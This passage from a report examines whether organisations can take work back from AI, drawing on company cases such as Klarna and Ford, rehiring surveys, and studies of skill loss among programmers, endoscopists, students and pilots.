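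It is also unclear what had gone wrong. Klarna has not published a measure of the lower quality that Siemiatkowski described, and it told CX Dive that response times had improved by 82% and repeat issues had fallen by 25% since the launch. Those figures could be consistent with his account if the assistant handled simple questions well and complicated ones badly, because simple questions are far more common and so count for more in the average. Siemiatkowski also thought it critical for the brand that customers know they can always reach a person, a reason that has little to do with errors.

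Klarna could offer this fairly easily because thousands of people were still answering its customers. An organisation that had handed every inquiry to AI would have had to recruit and train a service team from nothing. Klarna's experience provides little evidence of how hard that would be.

### Ford's 350 engineers

In June 2026 newspapers reported that Ford had brought back engineers after its AI failed to maintain the quality of its cars. Ford's own account is quite different from the Tom's Guide headline, *Ford replaced hundreds of engineers with AI*, which described people leaving, AI taking their jobs and the same people returning.

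Ford had added about 350 experienced engineers over three years. TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short* describes many of them as former employees and others as coming from Ford's suppliers. But Ford later said in a statement to Motor1, quoted in Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, that it had added them "through internal promotions or new talent", so some had never left. Ford has not said how many were promoted, newly hired or rehired.

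There is also no evidence that AI had taken 350 jobs at Ford. The company has cut about 5,300 salaried posts since 2020, according to The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026). But Charles Poon, its vice president of hardware engineering, was vague about why the experienced engineers had gone. Other American carmakers were also cutting office jobs.

Ford handed over part of its quality control. Chief operating officer Kumar Galhotra said that the company had relied "more and more" on automated quality systems without getting the results it wanted. Poon said that Ford had mistakenly thought giving its design requirements to AI would produce a high-quality product. According to The Next Web, experienced engineers had left before anyone put their knowledge into the tools, which then repeated the weaknesses in the information they received. Ford has not said when the handover began,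 but the hiring started in about 2023, so the early problems must have involved older tools than the AI agents now on sale.

The experienced engineers now run compulsory weekly reviews to look for possible failures in a design before it reaches a factory. They also train younger colleagues and reprogram the AI tools. Rosenholtz suggests that Ford brought the engineers back temporarily to train their replacements, but Ford did not say in its statement that the jobs are temporary.

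Ford returned some judgement about designs to people, but it kept much of its automation and expanded some of it. *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that an AI vision system checks hoses and electrical connections in 33 plants, using more than 1,000 cameras. When the system finds a fault, it alerts a worker, who corrects it before the part moves on. Ford also added more than 100,000 automated software tests and set up a software quality team of 40 people, according to The Next Web.

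The results are mixed. Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in JD Power's 2026 survey, which asks owners about problems in the first 90 days, with 152 problems per 100 vehicles. But by late June it had issued 51 recalls that year, covering more than 11 million vehicles, more than twice as many as any other carmaker. Recalls often concern cars designed years earlier, so Galhotra may be right that they will fall, though he could not say when.

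It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the engineers. In 2023 Ford also put engineering, manufacturing, suppliers and quality under one manager, and it introduced the new software tests in the same period. Chief executive Jim Farley said that lower warranty and recall costs were worth "hundreds and hundreds of millions of dollars", but he was describing the combined effect of all these changes. Ford has not published what the 350 engineers cost.

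Ford took three years to assemble 350 people, even though it is a very large, well-known employer and could recruit from its own suppliers. Those people had the necessary knowledge because other companies, and other parts of Ford, had kept employing engineers to do similar work.

### Firms that kept the AI

IBM is wrongly included in many lists of companies that regretted replacing staff with AI. Its AskHR agent answers employees' questions about matters such as holidays and pay, and carries out routine requests. In 2025 chief executive Arvind Krishna said AI had taken over the work of a couple of hundred people in human resources. IBM reports that the agent handles 94% of routine requests and people handle the rest.

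Stories then spread online that IBM had dismissed 8,000 people and had to hire as many back. The number probably comes from Krishna's 2023 forecast that AI could replace about 30% of 26,000 back-office jobs, or 7,800, within five years. IBM's total employment did rise, but Krishna explained that the company had used its savings to hire more programmers and salespeople, who did not take human resources work back from the agent. A company can therefore hire thousands of people while becoming less able to do a particular function without AI.

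L'Oréal has kept people in the process from the start. A customer service adviser who wanted to issue a discount code used to spend ten minutes clicking through about 15 screens, and now types a request to an AI tool instead. PYMNTS's *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) reports the company's figure of a 64% overall saving in time per case. Customers of its YSL Beauty and Kiehl's brands can also track orders and get answers.

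L'Oréal's advisers still deal with customers, so they would not have to relearn the whole job if the company withdrew the tool. However, if a case now takes 36% of the time it once did, L'Oréal would need almost 2.8 times as many working hours to serve the same number of customers at the old pace. Keeping people involved protects their knowledge better than AccComp's arrangement did, but a company that cuts its team to match the faster pace can still find it hard to go back.

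IBM and L'Oréal supplied their own figures, and companies rarely publicise disappointing ones. Neither company has had to do without its AI, so their successes, like AccComp's before it switched its program off, don't show whether they could.

### A forced exit from one supplier

In late February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using products from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, even though the products worked. Anthropic had wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon had refused to accept such limits. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

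Trump's order gave the Pentagon and some other users six months to phase out the products. Claude was in use on classified networks, partly inside software that other contractors had built, so users had to find every place where a system depended on it, connect another model, and rewrite and test the instructions they had written for Claude.

The work went mainly to other models rather than to people. The State Department, for example, switched its internal chatbot to an OpenAI model. Because this was only a change of supplier, the six months allowed for it do not indicate how long it would take to return work to people. AccComp needed about two years to show a clear recovery in one specialised part of accounting, even though its staff had stayed.

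The exit shows that a customer can lose access to an AI supplier for reasons unrelated to the product's quality or price. Federal agencies could turn to rival models because the order named only one company.

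## Surveys of how often work comes back

Surveys might show how often organisations take work back, which individual cases can't, because surveys also cover organisations where nothing newsworthy happened. Published results for AI range from about 5% to almost 70%, mainly because the companies behind the surveys counted different things.

### Outsourced work

Whitten and Leidner (2006), in *Bringing IT Back*, surveyed 160 firms that had outsourced. Seventy had continued with their supplier, 54 had backsourced and 36 had switched to another supplier. The firms that backsourced make up a third of the sample, but may not make up a third of outsourcing firms in general, because the study compared the three groups and needed enough firms in each, however rare they are in general. A rate also needs a period, since a third of firms backsourcing within two years would make outsourcing look like a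 failure, while a third over 15 years would be unremarkable.

Consultants reported more returns. McLaughlin and Peppard cite a 2005 Deloitte study in which 70% of companies had had "significant negative experiences" with outsourcing and 64% had taken services back in-house. But a company apparently counted towards the 64% if it had taken back even one service. Deloitte's result could therefore be true even if 95% of outsourced services stayed with their suppliers. A company with 20 outsourced services, each with an independent 5% chance of coming back, has a 64% chance of taking back at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰).

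In the same study, 35% of the companies had outsourced to concentrate on their core activities. Of those, 25% found that they had wrongly classed a function as non-strategic, and took it back. The 25% is easy to mistake for an overall rate of return, but it amounts to about 9% of all the companies and excludes those that backsourced for other reasons.

A 2005 study by DiamondCluster, another consulting firm, found that 51% of buyers had ended an outsourcing relationship abnormally in the previous 12 months, up from 21% a year earlier. Some of them will have switched suppliers, so the share that took work back must be lower. Customers also consider taking work back much more often than they do it. A study by the research firm XMG found that customers at least considered backsourcing, or taking back selected services, in almost 90% of contract renegotiations in the Asia-Pacific region. McLaughlin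 and Peppard nonetheless conclude that most unhappy companies try to work things out with their supplier.

### Employers that cut jobs because of AI

The highest figure for AI comes from Careerminds' *AI-led layoffs* (2026). Careerminds sells career help for people who have lost their jobs, and software for planning a workforce. It surveyed 600 human resources professionals who had made layoffs in the previous 12 months, and more than three-quarters said their organisation had cut jobs because of technology such as AI. Among organisations with AI-led layoffs, 32.7% had already rehired for a quarter to half of the roles they cut, and 35.6% for more than half.

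Together these groups make up 68% of the organisations. The share of roles that came back is less certain because the answers are in bands. The average organisation refilled between 26% and 60% of the roles it had cut, depending on where organisations fell within their bands.

Surveys by other companies found less rehiring. Orgvue, which sells software for designing and planning organisations, reports in *New research exposes the complexity of deploying AI systems in the workforce* (2026) that 32% of organisations that had cut jobs on the promise of savings from AI had to rehire staff. In July 2026, the recruitment company Robert Half found that 32% of hiring managers in the United States worked for organisations that had eliminated positions because of AI and later had to restore the same or similar ones, according to Hong (2026) in *'AI rebounding'*. The share in Canada was 34%, according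 to Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course*.

Careerminds' 68% is twice as high, even though it includes only employers that refilled at least a quarter of the roles. Some of the gap may arise because Orgvue counted only employers whose expected savings had not appeared, while Careerminds did not require this. The respondents probably differed too. Three surveys near one-third are better evidence than one at two-thirds, but they are not precise enough to distinguish 32% from 34%.

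All these shares cover only employers that cut jobs because of AI, but people often drop that qualification when they repeat the numbers. Robert Half's *The AI hiring paradox* shortens its own finding to "3 in 10 employers", which reads like a share of all employers. In an October 2025 survey of 321 customer service leaders by the research company Gartner (2026), only 20% had reduced staff because of AI. If a third of that group later restored some posts, they would make up about 7% of everyone surveyed.

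### Regret and prediction

Some widely repeated figures don't measure rehiring or whether work came back to people. In Orgvue's *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025), 39% of business leaders said they had made employees redundant as a result of deploying AI, and 55% of those leaders admitted making wrong decisions about the redundancies. A leader who had dismissed the wrong people could answer yes and still want agents to do the work.

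Orgvue's 32% and 55% come from different years and different questions, so the 23-point gap between them is not the share of employers who want their people back but can't get them. In the Careerminds survey, 41.2% of respondents said they would definitely approach the cuts differently, and another 50.3% said they would make selective changes. These answers also cover people who wish they had given longer notice.

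The research company Forrester is often credited with finding that 55% of employers regret laying people off for AI. TNW's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* attributes the figure to Forrester, and The Washington Times (2026) calls it an estimate from Forrester's *Future of Work* report. Orgvue had published the same percentage, for nearly the same admission, months earlier. Forrester may have repeated Orgvue's figure, so the two reports should not count as independent evidence.

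Forrester also predicted that employers would quietly reverse half of all AI-attributed layoffs, with the jobs returning offshore or at much lower pay. If the offshore staff worked for an outside supplier, the work would have switched to that supplier rather than returned to the organisation.

Gartner's rehiring forecasts have changed from one release to the next. In February 2026 it predicted that by 2027 half of the companies that had attributed job cuts to AI would rehire people for similar functions under different job titles. This would be true even if each of those companies hired only one person. In June Gartner expected employers to rehire "up to 30%" of displaced employees by 2029. In September it predicted that employers would need to rehire 30%, and in October, according to *AI rebounding will cost more* (Tilo, 2026), that they would rehire 30%. These forecasts are opinions from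 a company that sells advice on the subject, and it may never be possible to check them, because according to The Washington Times there is no reliable national count of workers who lost a job to a chatbot and later got it back.

### What workers report

*AI Rebounding* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a survey of workers rather than employers, commissioned by SHL, which sells tests for assessing employees. The online survey, conducted in June and July 2026, covered 2,036 employed adults, 1,029 in the United States and 1,007 in the United Kingdom. Among US respondents, 19.1% said that an employer had replaced them with AI and later asked them to return, compared with 13% in the UK and 16% overall.

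The American survey covered workers in general, but Hong's headline in Fortune presents the result as nearly 20% of the workers whom AI replaced. As a share of all workers, the result is much more dramatic and very hard to believe. About 160 million people work in the United States, so 19.1% would be around 30 million. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks layoff announcements, counted about 55,000 job cuts that American employers attributed to AI in 2025 and about 121,000 in the first ten months of 2026. Employers do not announce every cut or admit every reason, but for the survey result to be right, more than 99% of the cuts would have to be missing from those counts. Only 2.0% of firms told the Census Bureau last winter that AI had reduced their employment.

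Some respondents may have counted a change of duties as being replaced, or rushed through the questions. The sample also leaves out anyone who lost a job to AI and was still unemployed. An invitation to return may not lead to rehiring, since the worker can refuse it.

The answers about terms for going back are more useful, though they come from the same doubtful group. Canadian HR Reporter's *Are you sure you should be cutting those roles?* (2026) reports that 51% of the workers would want a substantial pay increase, 42% guarantees about job security, and 40% information on how AI would affect their role. Only 8% would refuse under any circumstances. If these questions went only to people who said they had been through it, the percentages are based on about 330 answers.

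The answers show the pay respondents said they would ask for, and SHL did not record what employers paid. They suggest higher wages, whereas Forrester forecast lower ones. Both could be right if employers find the old staff too expensive and hire cheaper people who have never done the work. Those employers would have a lower wage bill but would have to pay for more training.

### What personnel records show

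Visier, which sells workforce software, used data on 2.4 million employees at 142 companies rather than people's recollections. It found that employers rehired about 5.3% of the people they had laid off, according to Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking*. The rate had been fairly stable since 2018 but had recently risen.

Visier's data cover layoffs for every reason, and most had nothing to do with AI. A company that shuts a warehouse has no reason to rehire its packers, so the rehire rate after AI cuts could be higher. Visier could not determine what caused the recent rise. The earlier, stable years are still a useful baseline because they show that some people returned to their old employers long before AI was a plausible reason for layoffs.

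### Posts, people and functions

The main results look inconsistent until one compares what each company counted.

| Source | Who was included | What came back | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, 2005 | Companies that outsourced | Services, number unknown | 64% |
| Whitten and Leidner | 160 firms that outsourced | Work taken back in-house | 34% |
| Careerminds | Organisations with AI-led layoffs | At least a quarter of the roles cut | 68% |
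| Orgvue, 2026 | Organisations that cut jobs to save money with AI | Some staff | 32% |
| Robert Half, US | Managers whose organisations cut positions because of AI | The same or similar positions | 32% |
| SHL | Employed adults, US and UK | An invitation to return | 16% |
| Visier | People laid off for any reason | The same person, at the same employer | 5.3% |

An employer can restore a post without rehiring the person who held it. Suppose the insurer restores 16 of its 40 claims posts and fills two of them with former handlers. Those two are 5% of the original 40, which is about Visier's figure. The insurer would fall into Careerminds' group of employers that rehired for 25 to 50% of the roles they had cut. But the other 14 people would be new to the company and would not know its garages and lawyers, and the agents might still be settling most of the claims.

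The new hires might only check the agents' decisions, which would add to the insurer's headcount but leave claims handling with the agents. In the Careerminds survey, 54.6% of respondents said the technology needed more human oversight than they had expected, and 38% of the American managers in Robert Half's survey who had restored positions gave a similar reason. The Washington Times describes companies such as IBM, Salesforce and Google adding workers in redefined roles to help steer their AI. None of the employer surveys included a question on whether people were again doing the work without agents.

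A company with more customers may also restore positions even if its agents work perfectly, which can look like a reversal. Among the American managers who restored positions, 39% cited increased business demand, and 40% said the work required knowledge of the organisation that AI could not replace.

The original cuts may have had little to do with AI either. Citing Orgvue's 2026 research, TechIntelPro reports that economic conditions drove 43% of workforce reductions and restructuring drove another 31%. It also reports that 69% of human resources leaders said employers used AI to justify broader changes. Orgvue's *Fortune 500 companies struggling to deliver tangible benefits from AI* (2026) finds that AI contributed to fewer than 10% of restructurings. If a company blames AI for cuts it made because sales were weak, then hires again when sales recover, a survey will wrongly count the rehiring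 as a failure of AI.

Careerminds, Orgvue, Robert Half and SHL all have something to sell to employers who fear they cut too many jobs or the wrong ones. This gives them a reason to ask about regret and rehiring and to headline the most alarming result, though it does not make their numbers false. Deloitte and DiamondCluster sold advice on outsourcing, so the older figures have the same weakness.

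A more basic problem with using these surveys to measure how hard a return is is that a low rate of return can mean either that few employers want to go back or that few are able to. About two-thirds of the employers in the Orgvue and Robert Half surveys did not report restoring posts. Some were presumably satisfied with AI, some had cut too recently to know, and others may have wanted people back but found it too expensive.

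The rate may also change as AI improves. Employers in the Careerminds survey made their cuts between February 2025 and February 2026, and current agents are much more capable than the ones available then. An employer that hands work to agents today has less reason to expect the failures that led others to bring people back in 2025.

### How soon, and at what cost

Of these sources, only Careerminds gives figures on timing. It found that about 70% of organisations had started to rehire within six months (17.8% within the first three months and 52.1% in the next three). Only 2.1% waited more than a year.

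These figures could include almost no slow returns. According to Innovative Human Capital, the fieldwork took place on 12–14 February 2026, and the respondents had made layoffs in the preceding 12 months. An organisation that cut jobs in December could report a return only if it happened within about two months. The 2.1% who waited over a year must have been describing earlier layoffs.

The effect on the result can be large. Suppose employers spread their layoffs evenly over the year before the survey, and returns then come at a steady rate over the three years after each layoff. Only 17% of returns would come within six months. But the survey could detect a return that takes one month for eleven-twelfths of the layoffs, and one that takes 11 months for only the oldest twelfth. As a result, 75% of the returns it could detect would have come within six months, slightly more than Careerminds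 found.

Careerminds already found a great deal of rehiring, so many returns after AI cuts must have been quick. If they were all as slow as in this example, five-sixths of them would still be to come. The survey can't show how many slow returns will follow, or whether they will be harder.

These six months cover only the time before employers rehired. The probation service's 35 months ran until the work was formally transferred, and AccComp's two years covered relearning. The outsourcing surveys contain no comparable figure for the wait or the relearning.

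In the Careerminds survey, 30.9% of organisations spent more on bringing roles back than they had saved by cutting them, 42.4% broke even and 26.7% spent less. Careerminds wrote in the heading for these results that 75% found that the redundancies "cost more than they saved". That is wrong by its own figures, because it includes the organisations that broke even.

The answers can be roughly compared with figures from outsourcing. If a company dismisses staff who cost 1 million dollars a year and rehires after six months, it can't have saved more than 0.5 million dollars, and it saved less if it was paying for AI. If it broke even, bringing the work back cost at most half a year of the old staff's pay. The British contracts in which work came back, or was due to, had one-off costs of about 0.3 to 1.3 years of payments to the supplier, so the two costs seem roughly similar. But the British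 figures come mostly from settlements and official estimates, while the AI figure depends on what a human resources manager remembered and chose to include.

Neither figure includes the whole loss. Careerminds acknowledges that its cost results leave out lost productivity, lower morale and the loss of institutional knowledge. In response to a separate question, 32.9% of respondents said their organisation had lost critical skills with the people it laid off, and 28.1% said the remaining staff could not fill the gap. Axios cites an Orgvue estimate that a firm spends $1.27 on items such as severance and unemployment insurance for every dollar it saves through layoffs, not counting the cost of bringing anyone back.

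## Experiments on people who lose access to AI

An employer that brings people back finds out only afterwards whether they can still do the work. Researchers have measured more directly what programmers, doctors and students can do once they lose access to AI.

Output can fall when people lose access to AI even if they are as skilled as before, just as a carpenter works more slowly without a power saw. To detect a loss of skill, a study has to compare people's work after they lose AI with the work of people who never had it, or with their own work from before they had it.

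### Italy without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT from 1 April 2023 until late April over privacy concerns. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used the ban as a natural experiment. They followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared the four working days after the ban with the same weekdays a week earlier, then compared the change in Italy with the change in the other countries. This removes the effect of anything common to all four countries, such as the approach of Easter.

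The ban did not measurably reduce Italian programmers' output. On an average day, about 23% of users did some productive work on GitHub, such as submitting or reviewing code. The ban raised this share by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, and the margin of error makes a relative fall of more than about 4% unlikely. The only clear decline was in closing "issues" (fault reports and other requests on a project). Italians became about a third less likely to close one on a given day, though fewer than 2% of users did so on a normal day.

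Less experienced programmers did slightly more without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to be active in the first two working days, and they had more of their proposed changes accepted. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's faulty answers had been slowing them down, or that ChatGPT had distracted them. But the study counted anyone who opened a GitHub account in 2017 or later as less experienced, which is a rough measure because an experienced programmer can open a new account.

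Kreitmeir and Raschky's earlier version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported a much more alarming result, that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days after the ban. That figure covers only new software releases by users who listed an organisation on their profile. About 2.4% of these users published a release on a normal day, and the ban cut this by 1.2 percentage points. The other three measures of activity showed no significant change. The 2024 version replaces this one and uses over four times as many programmers.

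The ban was also easy to get around. Rival chatbots and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot remained available, and Italians searched for ways to reach ChatGPT through other countries. More importantly, ChatGPT was only four months old, too new for programmers to have lost their skills by relying on it. *Beyond Code* (2025) points out that the study covers only the immediate aftermath. The study shows that programmers who had recently gained a useful tool could manage for a week without it.

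### Losing help after a few minutes

Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports randomised trials with 1,222 participants who worked on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. Some of them had an AI assistant for about ten minutes and then lost it, according to the review *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026). They then solved fewer problems and gave up more often than people who had never had the assistant. The harm was greatest among those who had asked it for answers instead of hints.

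People don't forget arithmetic in ten minutes. Liu argues that they get used to immediate answers and become less willing to struggle with a problem. If so, they lost persistence rather than skill, and their persistence might recover quickly.

Another randomised experiment found no such harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants had to find the root cause of a problem, some with AI, and then everyone answered follow-up questions without it. Those who had used AI did no worse, and the less educated among them did slightly better. But the questions were about the task they had just finished, so those who had used AI may have been remembering a good answer it helped them find.

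People who choose to use AI may also differ from those who don't. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles in three phases and could ask AI for help only in the second. In the third phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, 11% fewer than those who hadn't, who solved 3.86. Weaker solvers had more reason to ask, so the AI may not have caused the whole gap. The study does show that people's scores with AI overestimated how well they would do without it, so managers who use such scores to judge whether a team could cope without AI may be too optimistic.

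*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) studied an experience closer to an outage at work, in which knowledge workers kept diaries during four days without language models. Diaries can record which parts of the job people found harder, but they don't measure output. They can also miss work that people no longer realise they should be doing, such as the tax allocations that AccComp's accountants left out.

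### Doctors who had used AI for months

The most discussed evidence that experienced workers lose skill comes from colonoscopy. A doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

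Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. Each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it in the three months afterwards. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, or about a fifth (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points).

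A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the fall in adenoma detection, because anything else that changed between the two periods could have caused it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the fall remained. But they could not fully adjust for why patients had needed an examination, because they did not know the reason for more than a third of them. They also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

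Chance may also have contributed to the fall. One centre started with a detection rate of 39.7%, much higher than the others, and had the largest fall. If an unusually good autumn had raised its starting rate, the rate would probably have fallen even without AI.

A comparison with similar centres that had not introduced AI would have helped. If their rates had also fallen by six points that winter, AI could not have been the reason.

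The results for days with AI add to the doubt, because the doctors then found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the original 28.4%. Both figures would be lower if the second group of patients had fewer adenomas, or if the doctors had become worse and the AI only partly made up for it. Budzyń and colleagues favour the second explanation and argue that trials of AI may exaggerate its benefit by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance it has already weakened.

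Critics raised several of these points. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. In a letter with the study's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors who rely on AI to spot growths may focus on other parts of the examination instead. They consider this shift unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that they had meant to generate a hypothesis, not settle the matter.

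A later Norwegian trial removed the AI completely. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Each doctor aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies before using AI, 100 with it and 100 after giving it up. The table shows how often doctors found adenomas in each phase of the Polish study and polyps of at least 5 millimetres in each phase of the Norwegian one, so the two countries' percentages are not directly comparable.

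| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after starting to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first phase and the last. Almost all of the improvement that the less experienced doctors seem to have kept disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctor did each examination. The three doctors in this group who had found the fewest polyps at the start did only 56 of its 476 examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average.

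The trial is reassuring but too small to rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. AI had not helped these doctors find more polyps, so they had little reason to depend on it. The less experienced doctors took about two years on average to complete the trial, and the practice they gained in that time could have hidden some loss of skill.

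Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Doctors may pay less attention while they expect AI to return, and recover once it has gone. If so, an organisation that took work back would regain some of its staff's ability without any training.

A longer Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a centre that had put AI in half of its examination units. The study covered 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Their detection rate without AI did not decline, and those who had started with high rates continued to improve. Experience other than working with AI could explain the improvement. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* also notes that the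 team included developers of the AI system. Doctors found more invasive cancers without AI than with it, which Okumura attributes in *Reply to Henry and East* mainly to unmeasured differences between patients, so the two groups of patients may not have been comparable.

It is therefore still uncertain whether experienced doctors lose any skill by using AI. All of these doctors also continued to do colonoscopies themselves, with AI also checking the images. Claims handlers who move to another department while agents settle the claims would get no practice at settling them.

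### Skills that people never learn

The evidence of harm is stronger for people who are still learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic task using a programming library (a collection of ready-made code) that was new to them. Everyone could search the web and read instructions, and a randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant. In a quiz straight afterwards, the engineers given AI averaged 50% and the others 67% (Lenharo, *Is AI ruining our skills?*, 2026). The engineers given AI did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check an agent's work.

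*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that engineers who used AI in a short task with a software library scored 0.74 standard deviations lower on a quiz about it than engineers who worked without AI. If scores followed a normal distribution, the average engineer with AI did worse than about 77% of those without it. Each group had only 26 people, so the true effect could plausibly be between 0.2 and 1.3 standard deviations. The engineers with AI did not finish the task significantly faster. However, they took the quiz immediately after the task, and some of them might have caught up if they had kept using the library at work.

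*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) studied 55 programming students and found that AI saved time. On one task, the students with AI took 5.9 minutes on average, compared with 11.4 minutes for the others. But just afterwards, only 48% of the students with AI could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 85% of those without it. In a later test, 41% of the students with AI could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. Someone who can't remember a line may still be able to write one, but an organisation taking back its software would have a problem if nobody remembered how the code worked.

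*When AI performs, what remains?* describes a much larger experiment, with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Some had unrestricted access to a tutor based on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. They got 48% better grades in practice but did 17% worse than the others in an exam without the tutor, a loss that did not show in their practice grades.

Other studies are less discouraging. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) examined 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Practice habits typical of AI use were associated with slower improvement in some groups but not in others. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also cites a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, whose results were in the opposite direction to Shen and Tamkin's. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an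 initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI performed better in later colonoscopies. They compared only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result.

AI therefore doesn't always prevent learning, and Liu's results suggest that it does less harm when people ask it for hints. But staff who let AI produce the answers may have little skill to regain when they lose access to it. They would then have to learn the work for the first time, as Amy did at AccComp, and an employer that counts them as experienced will underestimate how much training they need.

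### How much faster people relearn

People who once knew the work can relearn it faster than they first learned it. Psychologists measure this advantage as "savings", the share of the original learning time that a person avoids the second time. If a course took ten hours the first time and six hours the second, the savings are 40%.

Medical researchers have measured how much skill people keep more often than how fast they relearn it. *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* tested beginners a year after they took a course in stitching under a microscope. They had kept about 76% of their improvement in speed, 68% of their reduction in errors and 60% of their improvement in quality.

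These figures allow a rough estimate of savings, assuming the course took ten hours. If every hour had added the same amount of speed, people who had kept 76% of it would need another 2.4 hours to regain the rest. But beginners usually improve fastest at the start. If instead each hour closed the same fraction of the remaining gap to the best speed they could reach, and the course took them 95% of the way there, a year later they would be 72% of the way (0.76 × 0.95). They had first reached that level after about 4.3 hours, so they would have to repeat the other 5.7, and the savings would be 43%.

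| Assumption | Hours to relearn | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour adds the same amount | 2.4 | 76% |
| Progress slows as people improve | 5.7 | 43% |

If claims handling followed the same pattern, a former handler who had needed a year to learn the job would need about three to seven months to relearn it. This is only an illustration, because a claims handler with ten years' experience may forget much less than a beginner after a short course. But a handler also has to learn what has changed in the meantime, while surgical stitches stay the same.

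How quickly people lose a skill depends heavily on the type of skill. The review *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* reports that skills in emergency airway management and defibrillation decline within four to six months of training, and keyhole surgery skills within six to eight. Skill in inserting dialysis catheters lasts for more than a year. Results vary even for similar training. In one study, anaesthetists retained 80% of the airway skills they had learned on a simulator, while in another, trainee surgeons lost everything they had learned about a shoulder procedure within six months. Most of this research concerns novices and recent graduates.

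Speed and accuracy seem to suffer first. *Surgery and technical skill decay* describes two studies in which people learned an exercise on a surgical robot simulator and then stopped practising for six or 12 weeks. Afterwards, they were slower and made more errors. A team that had just taken work back might likewise know what to do but fall behind because it worked slowly.

### Pilots and manual flying

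Researchers have worried about automation's effect on skill for longer in aviation than in any other field. Airline pilots now spend most of a flight monitoring automatic systems, but have to take over when those systems fail. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how machines that improve a task can weaken the skills of the people who are supposed to step in.

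The best-known example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The automatic system returned control to the crew after detecting faulty airspeed readings, and the aircraft then stalled. According to *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, the accident report listed a lack of any training in manual handling at high altitude among the causes. This suggests the pilots may never have learned a skill they needed, whether or not they had also lost others.

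*Leans Illusion in Hexapod Simulator Facilitates Erroneous Responses to Artificial Horizon* cites an analysis of accidents in which over 60% involved manual handling errors, often when control passed from the automatic system to the pilot. Lost skill may not explain all of these errors, because pilots often have to take over when something has already gone wrong, and even a well-practised pilot may make mistakes then. The analysis also leaves out flights on which pilots took over and landed safely.

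Aviation authorities nonetheless take the risk seriously. The US Federal Aviation Administration has repeatedly told airlines that pilots must maintain their manual skills, according to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*. The airlines' trade association, IATA, also recommends regular manual flying, because using automation continuously could make pilots slower to recover an aircraft. Few office teams practise working without automation, although they too may have to take over at short notice.

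### Teams that have not practised for years

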